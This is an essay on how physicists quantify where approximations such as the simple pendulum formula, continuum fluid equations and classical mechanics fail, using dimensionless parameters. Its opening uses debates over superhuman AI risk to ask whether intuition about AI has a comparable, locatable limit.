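# How physics locates where an approximation breaks down, and whether AI has an analogue

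## What it means for an approximation to break down

An approximation's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough for the purpose. A post in Discover points out that Newton's theory of gravity is perfectly good for flying a rocket to the Moon but no good for black holes, so it doesn't fit the usual sorting of theories into right and wrong. Physicists can often state such a range in numbers, sometimes before anyone has the theory that takes over beyond it. Can anyone say, in a comparable way, where human intuition about artificial intelligence stops being reliable? Intuition here means judging whether something is plausible without an explicit calculation or theory.

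People already use such verdicts to settle large questions about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and many readers take that conclusion as a reason to doubt the argument. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, starts from the rule that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and then disputes the premises as well. In Idle Words' 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the speaker imagined visitors in funny robes with an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming, and suggested that alarm about AI deserves some of the same suspicion, even from listeners who find it persuasive. A more sympathetic review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Astral Codex Ten says people commonly reason that the thesis would change everything if true, that it isn't obviously true, and that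 such a change would be inconvenient, so the thesis must be false. The reviewer admits to treating falling sperm counts the same way.

Philosophers call the underlying move a Moorean argument, after G. E. Moore, who in *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) listed propositions that he claimed to know with certainty. A Moorean rejects a premise because it leads to a conclusion less believable than the premise itself. This is logically legitimate because a conclusion entailed by a set of premises must be at least as probable as the premises all being true. If four independent premises are each 90% likely, the chance that all are true is about 66%. Someone who gives the conclusion only 1% must therefore lower their confidence in a premise or raise it in the conclusion, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

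Relativity and quantum theory are the usual examples of physics overturning common sense. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, accepts that this happened and argues that it could be rational because the theories made surprising predictions that observers could check without believing them. Suppose someone gives a theory one chance in a thousand, and the theory predicts with certainty an observation that would have one chance in ten thousand if the theory were false. If the prediction is confirmed, the theory's probability rises to about 91%. Kelly thinks speculative philosophy has no comparable way to overturn common sense. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, objects that observation alone was never enough in physics either, since a rival to special relativity keeps the common-sense view of simultaneity and fits every possible experiment equally well; physicists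 prefer relativity because it is simpler. This dispute matters less for locating a limit than one might expect, because two theories that agree on every measurement also agree on where the older physics gives the wrong numbers.

Yudkowsky (2007) claimed in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say they didn't know. A commenter replied that the absurd-sounding things that came true are a self-selected sample, and that about half of one list of predictions from 1900, as he remembered it, had turned out roughly right. The objection seems sound, because a collection of famous failures shows that intuition has a limit somewhere but provides neither an error rate nor a quantity that grows as the limit approaches. Without those, nobody can infer from intuition's failure with relativity that it also fails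 for superhuman AI. Physicists have both for many approximations, and the pendulum is about the simplest example.

### A small parameter: the pendulum

Schoolbooks give the time a pendulum takes to swing across and back as T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The width of the swing doesn't appear in the formula, and strictly it should. Gravity pulls the bob back with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical, and the formula follows only after someone replaces sin θ with θ. With angles in radians, sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, so the replacement does little harm while θ is small. Keeping the omitted terms gives

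T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

where θ₀ is the widest angle the pendulum reaches.

An angle in radians is the length of an arc divided by its radius. θ₀ is therefore a dimensionless parameter, a ratio of two quantities of the same kind whose value does not depend on the units. It measures how large a neglected effect is. It is also an expansion parameter, because the result is a series in powers of θ₀, and the later terms can safely be left out while θ₀ is small. At 10 degrees, θ₀ is 0.175 and the first correction is 0.19%. At 90 degrees, θ₀ is 1.57 and the first correction is 15.4%, and the later terms bring the total to the exact value of 18.0%.

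Whether an error of 0.19% matters depends on the use. A clock designed with the schoolbook formula would lose about two and three quarter minutes a day if its pendulum swung 10 degrees to each side, but nobody timing a playground swing would notice the same percentage error. Saying where the approximation breaks down therefore requires a stated tolerance as well as a parameter. It also requires a rough idea of the series' coefficients. At 90 degrees, θ₀² is about 2.5, but the error stays modest because θ₀² is multiplied by 1/16. The series converges at every amplitude below 180 degrees, where the pendulum balances upside down and the period becomes infinite.

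Weingarten (2026), in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding*, uses sin θ ≈ θ for a pendulum as an example of an approximation in a narrow sense, a simplification inside a model. An idealization, on the same account, misrepresents what the model is about. Putting the sine back repairs the pendulum formula, because the exact equation is already available. Repairing an idealization may take another theory, as it does for the flow of air.

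### Air as a continuous fluid

Air consists of molecules with a lot of empty space between them. The Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, treat air as a continuous substance with a density, a velocity and a temperature at every point. This approximation works when molecules collide so often that each small patch of gas settles into equilibrium before its surroundings change much.

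The relevant length is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In air at room temperature and ordinary pressure it is about 68 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Dividing it by the size of the flow, such as the width of a pipe, gives the Knudsen number, Kn, which bears the name of the Danish physicist Martin Knudsen:

Kn = mean free path / size of the flow

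In orbit, at an altitude of 400 km, the mean free path is about 16 km. A cubic metre there holds very roughly 10¹⁴ molecules, against 2.5 × 10²⁵ at the ground, and the mean free path is inversely proportional to the density. The mean free path at this altitude varies considerably with the Sun's activity, but not enough to affect the comparison.

| Flow | Mean free path | Size | Knudsen number | Regime |
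| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air in a pipe | 68 nm | 1 cm | 0.0000068 | Continuum |
| Air in a microscopic channel | 68 nm | 1 micrometre | 0.068 | Slip |
| Air around a satellite at 400 km | 16 km | 2 m | 8,000 | Free molecular |

By convention, the fluid equations hold without correction up to a Knudsen number of about 0.001. Between 0.001 and 0.1, they still work in the body of the gas, but the layer touching a wall slides along it instead of sticking, and engineers have to correct for this slip. In the transitional regime, from 0.1 to 10, collisions between molecules and collisions with the walls both matter. Above 10, molecules rarely collide with one another, and engineers calculate the drag on a satellite by adding up the impacts of individual molecules.

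The size of the error explains the first of these boundaries. For gas flowing between two parallel plates that scatter molecules in all directions, slip raises the flow above the uncorrected prediction by a fraction of about 6 Kn. At Kn = 0.001 the error is 0.6%, small enough for most engineering. Some textbooks put the boundary at 0.01, which allows errors of several percent. In the 1 micrometre channel the error is 41%, much larger than a Kn of 0.068 might suggest. For a round pipe the factor is about 8, and the error in the 1 cm pipe is 0.005%.

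When physicists don't know such a coefficient, they commonly assume it is of order one unless something explains why it is not. This assumption is called naturalness. The pendulum's 1/16 and the channel's 6 are both loosely of order one, but they shift the practical limit by roughly a factor of ten, in opposite directions.

A single Knudsen number for a whole flow can mislead even when the coefficient is known. Take an aircraft 10 metres long flying at twice the speed of sound. The mean free path around it is a fraction of a micrometre, so its overall Knudsen number is a few hundred-millionths, and on that figure the fluid equations should be superb. But a shock wave stands in front of the aircraft, and a shock wave is only several mean free paths thick however large the aircraft is. Within that thickness the density more than doubles. For such cases engineers use a local version:

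local Kn = mean free path × |gradient of density| / density

The local Knudsen number is the fraction by which the density changes over one mean free path, and the same ratio can be defined for temperature or speed. Inside the shock it is around 0.2. A common rule for high-speed flow is that the fluid equations are unreliable wherever the local number exceeds 0.05. Researchers arrived at this threshold by comparing fluid calculations with simulations of individual molecules. In the thin wake behind a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, the local number is also too high for the fluid equations, even though the global number is low.

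### Deriving the equations and their error together

So far the Knudsen number has looked like a sensible ratio with some rules of thumb attached. The reason it works comes from kinetic theory, the finer description that James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann developed in the nineteenth century. Kinetic theory keeps track of f, the number of molecules at each place with each velocity. Molecules flying from place to place change f, and so do collisions. If one measures distance in units of the flow's size, and time in units of how long a typical molecule takes to cross it, Boltzmann's equation becomes

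∂f/∂t + v·∇f = (1/Kn) C(f)

where C(f) stands for the effect of collisions. When Kn is small, the factor 1/Kn is huge, and the two sides can balance only if C(f) is close to zero. Collisions cancel out exactly when the velocities follow the bell-shaped distribution of a gas in equilibrium. So at small Kn the gas has to stay near equilibrium everywhere, and its departure from equilibrium is proportional to Kn.

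Sydney Chapman and David Enskog, working independently in the 1910s, turned this into a systematic expansion:

f = f₀ + Kn f₁ + Kn² f₂ + …

With f₀ alone, one gets the equations of an ideal fluid that has no viscosity and conducts no heat. Adding f₁ gives the Navier–Stokes equations, complete with formulas for the viscosity and the heat conductivity in terms of how molecules collide. The terms from f₂ are the leading part of what Navier–Stokes leaves out in the body of the gas. The same calculation thus produces the approximation and an estimate of its error. (Slip arises in a thin layer at the wall, and needs a separate calculation with the same Boltzmann equation.)

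Extending the fluid equations to include f₂ makes them unstable. Disturbances of very short wavelength grow without limit, whereas in a real gas they would die away. The next term in an expansion can therefore be a poor correction even when it gives a good estimate of the error.

Fluid dynamics also provides most of the terms physicists use for such limits. An effective theory is built to hold only in a stated range of scales, and uses a few measured constants to account for the effects of everything outside that range. In hindsight, the Navier–Stokes equations are an effective theory. Everything about molecules that matters to the flow in a pipe enters through the viscosity, the heat conductivity and a few similar constants, which a laboratory can measure without assuming that molecules exist. This works because of scale separation, a wide gap in size, energy or time between what the theory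 describes and what it leaves out. For the 1 cm pipe, the gap is a factor of about 150,000.

The breakdown scale is the magnitude at which the terms an effective theory leaves out become as large as those it keeps. For air treated as a continuous fluid, this scale is a length, roughly the mean free path at ground level and kilometres in orbit. A successor theory replaces an approximation outside its domain and explains why it worked inside that domain. Here the successor is kinetic theory, which has limits too. Boltzmann's equation assumes that molecules are far apart compared with their own size. The parameter for that assumption is the number of molecules in a cube one molecular diameter wide, which is about 0.001 in ordinary air and near one in a liquid, where the equation fails.

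In particle physics the relevant scale is usually an energy. Levi (2023), in *A theory of theories*, describes how theorists cut off an effective theory at about the mass of the lightest particle they have omitted, which splits a problem with many scales into separate problems with one scale each. Weingarten describes such theories as designed to lose validity at specific energies, and Hartmann, in *A theory of everything will never work at all scales*, likens them to maps made for particular terrains. Designing a theory with a limit in mind is a modern attitude. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes wrote down excellent equations for fluids in the first half of the nineteenth century, but they did not intend to mark where the equations would fail.

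### What happens past the limit

Fluid equations fail, sometimes badly, when the Knudsen number (Kn) is large. For gas pushed through a narrow channel, the standard equations predict that the flow, in suitably scaled units, keeps falling as Kn rises. Knudsen's experiments of 1909 showed the flow falling to a minimum near Kn = 1 and then rising, so beyond the minimum the equations predict a change in the wrong direction.

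In other cases the equations give correct results even outside the conditions that justify them. A fluid calculation gets the interior of a strong shock wave wrong, but it still gives the correct density, pressure and speed behind the shock, because conservation of mass, momentum and energy fixes those values whatever happens inside. Fluid equations also reproduce much of the pattern in which debris flies out when protons strike heavy nuclei at very high energy, even though the fireball is so small, and changes so steeply from place to place, that its Knudsen number approaches one. In simplified kinetic models, very different starting states converge on fluid-like behaviour before the gradients have become small. Physicists still disagree about how much of the pattern in these small collisions comes from fluid flow.

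A large expansion parameter removes the reason to expect a good answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is bad. The equations may still be right, by luck or for some reason outside the expansion, and only a better theory or a measurement can settle whether they are. The same would apply to a Moorean argument about AI. If someone proved that superhuman AI lies outside the domain of ordinary intuition, sounding absurd would no longer be a good reason to reject a conclusion about it, but we still wouldn't know whether the conclusion was true.

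### Four questions

Air is an unusually well-understood case. Four questions help identify what physicists had to work with there, and they apply equally to other approximations in physics and to judgments about AI.

1. Which quantity marks the limit? For a gas it is the Knudsen number, preferably the local one.

2. How did people find its threshold? For the onset of slip, kinetic theory gives the size of the error, and a tolerance of about 1% then gives the conventional 0.001. The 0.05 rule for high-speed flow came from comparing two kinds of simulation.

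3. Did they need a successor theory? For gases the answer is mostly yes, with a qualification. In 1860 Maxwell inferred a mean free path of about 57 nanometres for air from its measured viscosity, so a constant of the fluid theory contained the information about where that theory would fail. One can even combine the viscosity, the density and the speed of sound into a length without mentioning molecules, and for air it comes to 44 nanometres. But nobody had a reason to read that length as a limit until there was a theory of molecules to explain it.

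4. Did the warning come before the failure? For spaceflight it did, by a wide margin: the aerodynamicist Hsue-shen Tsien sorted flows into regimes by Knudsen number in 1946, eleven years before the first satellite. Robert Millikan had less benefit from it. Around 1910 he was measuring the charge of the electron with oil drops about a micrometre across, and the charge appeared to grow as the drops got smaller. The standard formula for drag was failing because the drops were no longer large compared with the mean free path, a length that Maxwell had estimated half a century earlier.

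## Classical mechanics: limits located by relativity and quantum theory

Unlike Millikan, who could have looked up the mean free path, nineteenth-century astronomers and chemists who got wrong numbers from Newton's mechanics had no comparable quantity to look up. Relativity and quantum theory eventually explained these errors, and each provided dimensionless parameters for telling when classical mechanics is safe to use. In both cases, the errors had been on record for decades before anyone could write down the parameter with confidence.

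### Two ratios from relativity

One of relativity's parameters is v/c, an object's speed divided by the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second). The object's true kinetic energy exceeds Newton's ½mv² by a fraction of roughly ¾(v/c)². At a tenth of the speed of light, the error is 0.75%.

The other parameter measures the strength of gravity:

GM/(rc²)

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the mass of the attracting body and r is the distance from its centre. The ratio GM/(rc²) is the energy an object of mass m needs to escape from that distance, divided by its rest energy mc². For a circular orbit, Newton's theory gives v² = GM/r, so GM/(rc²) equals (v/c)² and either ratio can be used. The last row of the table describes a neutron star, the collapsed remnant of a larger star, with 1.4 times the Sun's mass and a radius of 12 km.

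| Place | GM/(rc²) | v/c on a circular orbit there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's surface | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000026 |
| Mercury's orbit | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00016 |
| Surface of a neutron star | 0.17 | 0.4 |

Based on these values, we would expect Newton's theory to be very accurate for Mercury and inaccurate near a neutron star. Both expectations are correct, yet astronomers found the theory's error by observing Mercury.

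### Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun is called the perihelion. If the Sun were the only other body, Newton's law would keep the perihelion fixed. The pull of the other planets turns it by about 530 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the observed motion is about 43 arcseconds more per century.

The relativistic calculation is short. Let u be 1/r and φ the angle Mercury has travelled round the Sun. The shape of the orbit then obeys

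d²u/dφ² + u = GM/ℓ² + 3(GM/c²)u²

where ℓ is the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass. Newton's theory has the same equation without the last term. Compared with the u on the left, that term is smaller by a factor of 3GM/(rc²). For an orbit close to a circle of radius r, a small departure δ from the circle obeys

d²δ/dφ² + (1 − 6GM/(rc²)) δ = 0

Without the correction, δ repeats after exactly one turn, so the orbit closes. The correction increases the angle between one perihelion and the next to 2π(1 + 3GM/(rc²)), so the perihelion advances by 6πGM/(rc²) on each orbit. For a more elongated ellipse, the same formula holds with r replaced by a(1 − e²), where a is half the ellipse's long axis and e is its eccentricity.

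For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 km. For Mercury, a(1 − e²) is 55.5 million km. The ratio is 2.66 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying by 6π gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415.2 orbits in a century:

0.1035 × 415.2 = 43.0 arcseconds

A parameter near 10⁻⁸ produced a visible error because the effect accumulates over many orbits. The perihelion moves 23 km per orbit, which adds up to 9,600 km in a century, about twice Mercury's diameter. Relativity also makes Mercury run slightly ahead and behind within each orbit, but those shifts are a matter of kilometres, cancel out, and were too small for astronomers of the time to detect. The error does not grow as a fraction of the angle Mercury has travelled. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 43 arcseconds is 8 × 10⁻⁸ of that total angle, three times the parameter. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*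 notes that the relativistic effect appeared once astronomers knew Mercury's orbit to about one part in 10⁸.

A precise enough measurement can reveal a tiny effect, just as a long wait can. The Earth moves round the Sun at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so (v/c)² is again 10⁻⁸. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of that size from the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Their light paths were 11 metres long, about 20 million wavelengths, and they expected a shift of 0.4 of a wavelength. The shift they found was at most a small fraction of that.

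### An unseen planet, or a different law

Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who discovered the excess, had good reason to trust Newton. In 1846 he had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. *Urbain Jean Joseph Leverrier* (Lévy, 2008) recounts that Le Verrier knew by 1843 that Mercury's motion disagreed with theory. In 1859 he put the unexplained advance at 38 arcseconds a century. On 12 September, according to MacTutor's *12th September*, he told the Academy of Sciences that the cause was either an undiscovered planet (Vulcan) or a second asteroid belt close to the Sun. According to Lévy, he preferred a group of bodies because a single one would have to be about as large as Mercury, and somebody would have seen it.

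*The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), which weighs a newer case for an unseen planet, lists Vulcan as a false alarm. Le Verrier's successors could use the 43 arcseconds to relate Vulcan's mass to its distance from the Sun, but not to determine either one separately, and astronomers searched for decades without confirming anything. For both Uranus and Mercury, the calculation rested on Newton's law and a list of the known bodies, and Le Verrier rejected the list because he found it less believable than the law. A Moorean argument involves the same choice. He was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, though nothing in the Mercury data of 1859 distinguished the two cases.

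Other people changed the law of gravity. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) describes how the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with the power 2.00000016 of the distance instead of the power 2. This fits Mercury's orbit, but it also turns every other orbit by the same angle per circuit, whatever its size. The Moon circles the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its orbit would turn by about 140 arcseconds per century. By 1903, Ernest Brown's calculations of the lunar orbit had ruled out this extra turning.

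A finite speed for gravity was the more promising idea, though an early result had counted against it. Early in the century Pierre-Simon Laplace pictured gravity as travelling outward and striking a moving planet slightly from the front. This produces an error proportional to v/c, which for Mercury is about 6,000 times larger than (v/c)². From the Moon's motion he concluded that gravity must travel at least seven million times faster than light.

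Between 1870 and 1900 several physicists tried again with laws borrowed from electricity, in which the force depends on how the bodies move and the effects proportional to v/c cancel. *On the origin of the anomalous precession of Mercury's perihelion* collects their results. Félix Tisserand got 14.1 arcseconds from Wilhelm Weber's law, and a law of Bernhard Riemann's type gave 28. Maurice Lévy combined the two to get the full anomalous precession, which the article calls a purely formal development. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, also got the full amount in 1898. *When effective theories predict* (2011) reports that Gerber's law drew the attention of the physicist Ernst Mach and much harsh criticism. One complaint about all such proposals was that their inventors had chosen them arbitrarily and could test them on nothing else.

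Even Einstein needed more than one attempt. The draft theory that he published with Marcel Grossmann in 1913 gives 18 arcseconds. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021) dates most of that calculation, which Einstein made with his friend Michele Besso, to June 1913. On 18 November 1915 he told the Prussian Academy of Sciences that his new theory, general relativity, gives 43. *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) quotes the figure he compared it with, 45 ± 5. No constant in the theory had been free for him to adjust. (Lévy credits the explanation to Karl Schwarzschild in 1916, but Schwarzschild's exact solution came after Einstein's lecture.)

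| Theory | Extra advance per century | Advance per orbit, as a multiple of πGM/(rc²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weber's law, applied to gravity | 14″ | 2 |
| Einstein and Grossmann's draft | 18″ | 2.5 |
| A law of Riemann's type | 28″ | 4 |
| General relativity | 43″ | 6 |

The last column suggests that people before Einstein had more to go on than I've allowed so far.

 Anyone who suspected that light's speed matters for gravity could have guessed the size of the effect without a theory. As its subtitle announces, *When effective theories predict* argues that Mercury's anomaly was inevitable. One way to see why is to treat Newton's law as the first term of an effective theory and write the gravitational energy as

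−(GMm/r)(1 + k GM/(rc²) + …)

with k an unknown number. The extra term turns Mercury's perihelion by 14.3 arcseconds a century times k. Naturalness, the assumption that k is of order one, then leads to an estimate of the right size, and the true advance corresponds to k = 3. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody could have located the limit before 1915. Its weak point is the choice of c. Laplace's argument pointed to a speed millions of times greater, and with that speed in the formula the predicted effect vanishes. The electrical laws made c a reasonable guess, but general relativity made it more than a guess.

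### Heat capacities that came out too low

The study of heat revealed a different fault in classical mechanics. The heat capacity of a substance is the energy needed to warm it by one degree, and classical mechanics predicts it through the equipartition theorem. According to this theorem, in thermal equilibrium every independent motion whose energy depends on the square of a speed or displacement has the same average energy, ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is now Boltzmann's constant. The predicted heat capacity therefore depends only on the number of these motions.

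For gases, the easiest quantity to compare with experiment is the ratio of the heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume, because it determines the speed of sound. If a molecule's energy has f such terms, the predicted ratio is 1 + 2/f. A single atom moving in three directions has f = 3, which gives a ratio of 1.67. A two-atom molecule can also rotate about two axes, so f = 5 and the ratio is 1.40. Its atoms can also vibrate along the bond, which adds two terms, one for their motion and one for the stretching of the bond, and lowers the predicted ratio to 1.29. Air consists almost entirely of two-atom molecules, and its measured ratio is 1.40, the value predicted for molecules that rotate but do not vibrate.

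Maxwell knew of the problem from the start. In 1860 he calculated a heat capacity ratio of 1.33 for rotating molecules, but the measured value was 1.41, and he told the British Association that this disagreement overturned the whole hypothesis. In 1875 he called it the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had met. Boltzmann had suggested that molecules might exchange energy with the ether, but Maxwell replied that this would only raise the calculated heat capacity, which was already too high.

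The physicist Lord Kelvin made this problem the second of his two "clouds" in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900. The first cloud was the motion of the Earth through the ether. In the published version, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light*, Kelvin (1901) admits that he can find no flaw in Michelson and Morley's experiment. He considers a suggestion by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that the apparatus shrinks by one part in a hundred million along its direction of motion. A footnote identifies this fraction as (v/c)², the square of the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light. Kelvin mentioned the fraction in connection with the shrinking of a stone slab and did not present it as a measure of where Newton's mechanics fails.

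Textbooks often tell this story wrongly. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, checked thirteen retellings and found an error in every one. Twelve said the second cloud was the spectrum of light from hot bodies, which Kelvin never mentioned. He thought the first cloud was "very dense" and wrote 45 paragraphs about the second, and he did not call either one small.

Besides the ratio for air, Kelvin cited mercury vapour, which behaves like a gas of single atoms with f = 3 yet has many lines in its spectrum. He took the lines as evidence of many internal vibrations. Equipartition would give each vibration a share of the energy, and the ratio would fall almost to 1. His assistant William Anderson also worked through more than five thousand collisions by hand, drawing the speeds from shuffled cards. In one run of 300 collisions, two averages differed by a factor of 2.41, though Kelvin said equipartition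 required them to be equal. Kelvin concluded that the simplest solution was to deny the theorem. That July, in *Referee's report by William Thomson, Lord Kelvin*, Kelvin (1900) advised the Royal Society against publishing James Jeans's paper on the distribution of molecular energy, and quoted Maxwell's remark about the greatest difficulty.

In *The Law of Partition of Kinetic Energy*, Rayleigh defended Maxwell's reasoning as substantially correct and said it fully covered one of Kelvin's earlier test cases. In hindsight, Rayleigh was right that the theorem follows from classical mechanics. Kelvin was right that real molecules violate it, which they do because they don't obey classical mechanics.

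Engineers treat a stiff enough rod as rigid. Rayleigh observed that under equipartition a bond between two atoms never becomes rigid in this sense, because the vibration holds as much energy in a stiff bond as in a feeble one. He came close to identifying what classical mechanics lacked, which was an energy belonging to the bond that one could compare with kT to decide whether the vibration can be ignored.

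### Einstein's formula of 1907

Max Planck supplied the missing constant in 1900, in his work on the light from hot bodies. Planck's constant h, divided by 2π, is ħ, equal to 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. In 1907 Einstein assumed that an atom vibrating at angular frequency ω can take up energy only in steps of ħω. Its average thermal energy is then

E = ħω / (e^x − 1), with x = ħω/kT

If the steps are small compared with kT, this is nearly the classical value kT. If they are large, most atoms never receive enough energy for a single step. An atom in a solid can vibrate in three directions, so its heat capacity is

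C = 3k × x²e^x / (e^x − 1)²

The factor 3k is the classical answer, and the rest is the fraction of it that survives.

| ħω/kT | Heat capacity as a share of the classical value |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.45% |

For small x the error is about x²/12, so the classical formula is still only 8% off at x = 1, but it becomes badly wrong at larger x.

The heat capacity of diamond had puzzled chemists since Heinrich Weber measured it in the 1870s. At room temperature it is about a quarter of the classical value, and it rises towards that value as the diamond heats up. Diamond's carbon atoms are light and stiffly bonded, so they vibrate fast. Einstein fitted the data with ħω/k = 1,300 kelvin. At 300 kelvin, x = ħω/kT = 4.3, and his formula gives 25% of the classical value. The same parameter explains the heat capacity of air. For the vibration of a nitrogen molecule at room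 temperature, x is about 11, and less than 0.2% of the classical contribution remains. For its rotation, the corresponding ratio is about 0.01, and the classical count is accurate. Classical mechanics can therefore be accurate for one motion of a molecule and fail badly for another.

Einstein found the right parameter, but his model of the solid was crude. His formula predicts that the heat capacity of a cold solid falls exponentially as the temperature drops, whereas in many solids the measured value falls as the cube of the temperature. Peter Debye explained the difference in 1912. Atoms vibrate together at a range of frequencies, and the slow vibrations stay active longest as the solid cools.

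### Action and wavelength

The ratio ħω/kT works for vibrations in thermal equilibrium. A more general test compares the action of a motion with ħ. Both have units of energy multiplied by time, or equivalently momentum multiplied by distance. When the action is many times ħ, classical mechanics usually describes the motion well.

For a pendulum with a 1 kg bob on a 1 metre string, swinging 10 degrees to each side, energy divided by angular frequency is 0.048 joule-seconds, or about 4.5 × 10³² times ħ. For the electron in Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, momentum times radius is exactly ħ. For a vibration with energy kT, the action is kT/ω, and dividing it by ħ gives 1/x, where x is Einstein's parameter.

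For a gas or a liquid the convenient test is a length. Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s that every particle has a wavelength h/(mv). At temperature T, a typical value is the thermal wavelength

λ = h / √(2πmkT)

The particles of a gas behave like separate small bodies if their de Broglie wavelength λ is much shorter than the distance between neighbouring particles. If λ is comparable to that distance or longer, the particles' waves overlap and the classical picture of a gas fails.

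| Substance | Thermal wavelength | Distance between particles | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen gas at 300 K | 0.019 nm | 3.4 nm | 0.006 |
| Liquid helium at 4 K | 0.44 nm | 0.38 nm | 1.2 |
| Conduction electrons in copper at 300 K | 4.3 nm | 0.23 nm | 19 |

The electrons in a copper wire at room temperature are much further outside the classical domain than liquid helium, because they are so light and densely packed. Classical theory predicts that they raise copper's heat capacity by half, but they contribute less than 2% of that amount.

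### Seven thousand atoms

Experiments on matter waves show that size alone does not decide whether quantum effects appear, even though all of these formulas contain the mass. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that sent lumps of sodium through three gratings made of ultraviolet light. Each lump was about 8 nanometres across and could contain more than 7,000 atoms, with a mass above 170,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom has a mass of about one dalton). In *Research team shows nanoparticles adhere to quantum mechanics* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Pedalino says that people would intuitively expect such a large lump of metal to behave classically.

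The lumps flew at about 160 metres per second and had wavelengths of 10 to 22 femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the lumps. The bright stripes of the first grating ionized and removed some lumps, and the rest passed through narrow dark stripes 133 nanometres apart. Confining a particle like this makes its sideways momentum uncertain, so its wave spreads out. The second grating shifted the wave. The team then moved the third grating across the beam while counting the lumps that came through, and the count rose and fell in regular fringes.

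Classical particles passing through a series of gratings also cast striped shadows, so fringes alone could not have distinguished quantum from classical behavior. The team therefore varied the laser power of the second grating and measured how the contrast of the fringes changed. The measurements matched the quantum calculation and clearly disagreed with the classical one.

The difference between the quantum and classical calculations depends on L/L_T, where L is the distance between gratings, 0.983 metres, and L_T is the Talbot length, the square of the grating period divided by the de Broglie wavelength. The quantum formula for the contrast contains sin(πL/L_T), which the classical formula replaces with πL/L_T, just as the simple pendulum approximation replaces sin θ with θ. For a 170,000-dalton particle at 160 metres per second, πL/L_T is 2.6 and its sine is 0.55, so the classical formula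 is far off. For a million-dalton particle at the same speed, the two values are 0.44 and 0.42.

Pedalino and colleagues also sent through heavier lumps, of 400,000 to a million daltons. The fringes were much clearer, with a contrast of 66% instead of 10%, but they were not evidence of quantum behaviour, because classical and quantum theory predict nearly the same pattern for these lumps. Slowing them to about 25 metres per second would make the two predictions differ again. A change in speed alone can therefore move a lump across the limit.

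This also qualifies the rule about action. The momentum of a 170,000-dalton lump times the grating period is nearly 60 million times ħ, which would seem safely classical. But the fringes depend on the difference in action between neighbouring paths through the gratings. This is roughly the mass times the square of the grating period, divided by the flight time between gratings, or about 1.2h. As with the shock wave in front of an aircraft, an overall number can be well within the range where the approximation holds while the relevant local number is outside it.

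A grain of dust one micrometre across shows why we don't see interference in everyday life. After passing slits a micrometre apart, the grain would have to drift undisturbed for more than two weeks to bring the same difference down to h. Collisions with air molecules and the exchange of heat radiation would destroy the interference almost at once. For the sodium experiment, the team cooled the source to 77 kelvin and kept the beam in an ultra-high vacuum.

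Physicists rank these experiments in several ways. Single atoms have been in two places half a metre apart, while a vibrating crystal with an effective mass of 16 micrograms has spread over only 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Pedalino and colleagues use a scale called macroscopicity, which measures how strongly an experiment rules out changes to quantum theory that would make large objects classical. Their value of 15.5 is an order of magnitude beyond earlier experiments. According to SciTechDaily's *Quantum Reality Gets Stranger*, an electron would have to stay in a superposition for about 100 million years to provide as strong a test. Starr (2026), in *Physicists Created a Record-Breaking Schrödinger's Cat With Some of The Weirdest Atoms*, describes physicists competing on a different measure, how far apart the states in a superposition can be. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and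 entanglement in mechanical systems*, argue that physicists must define a macroscopic quantum state before they can judge how well experiments probe the theory's large-scale limits.

### What a careful physicist of 1890 could have known

By 1890 there was good evidence that something was wrong with classical mechanics. Simon Newcomb had refined the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion to 42.95 arcseconds per century in 1882. The measured heat capacities of air and diamond were lower than theory predicted, and Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the ether. Each of these anomalies is a disagreement between theory and measurement under conditions that had been tested. A located limit is more useful because it specifies a quantity and a threshold, which also apply to conditions nobody has tested yet.

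Before relativity, a physicist could have written down the quantity that indicates where Newton's law of gravity breaks down, 2GM/(rc²). John Michell calculated in 1783 that a star as dense as the Sun and 500 times its diameter would pull back its own light, which is equivalent to this ratio reaching one. But Michell was applying Newton's law to light, and he had no reason to take the ratio as a sign that the law might fail.

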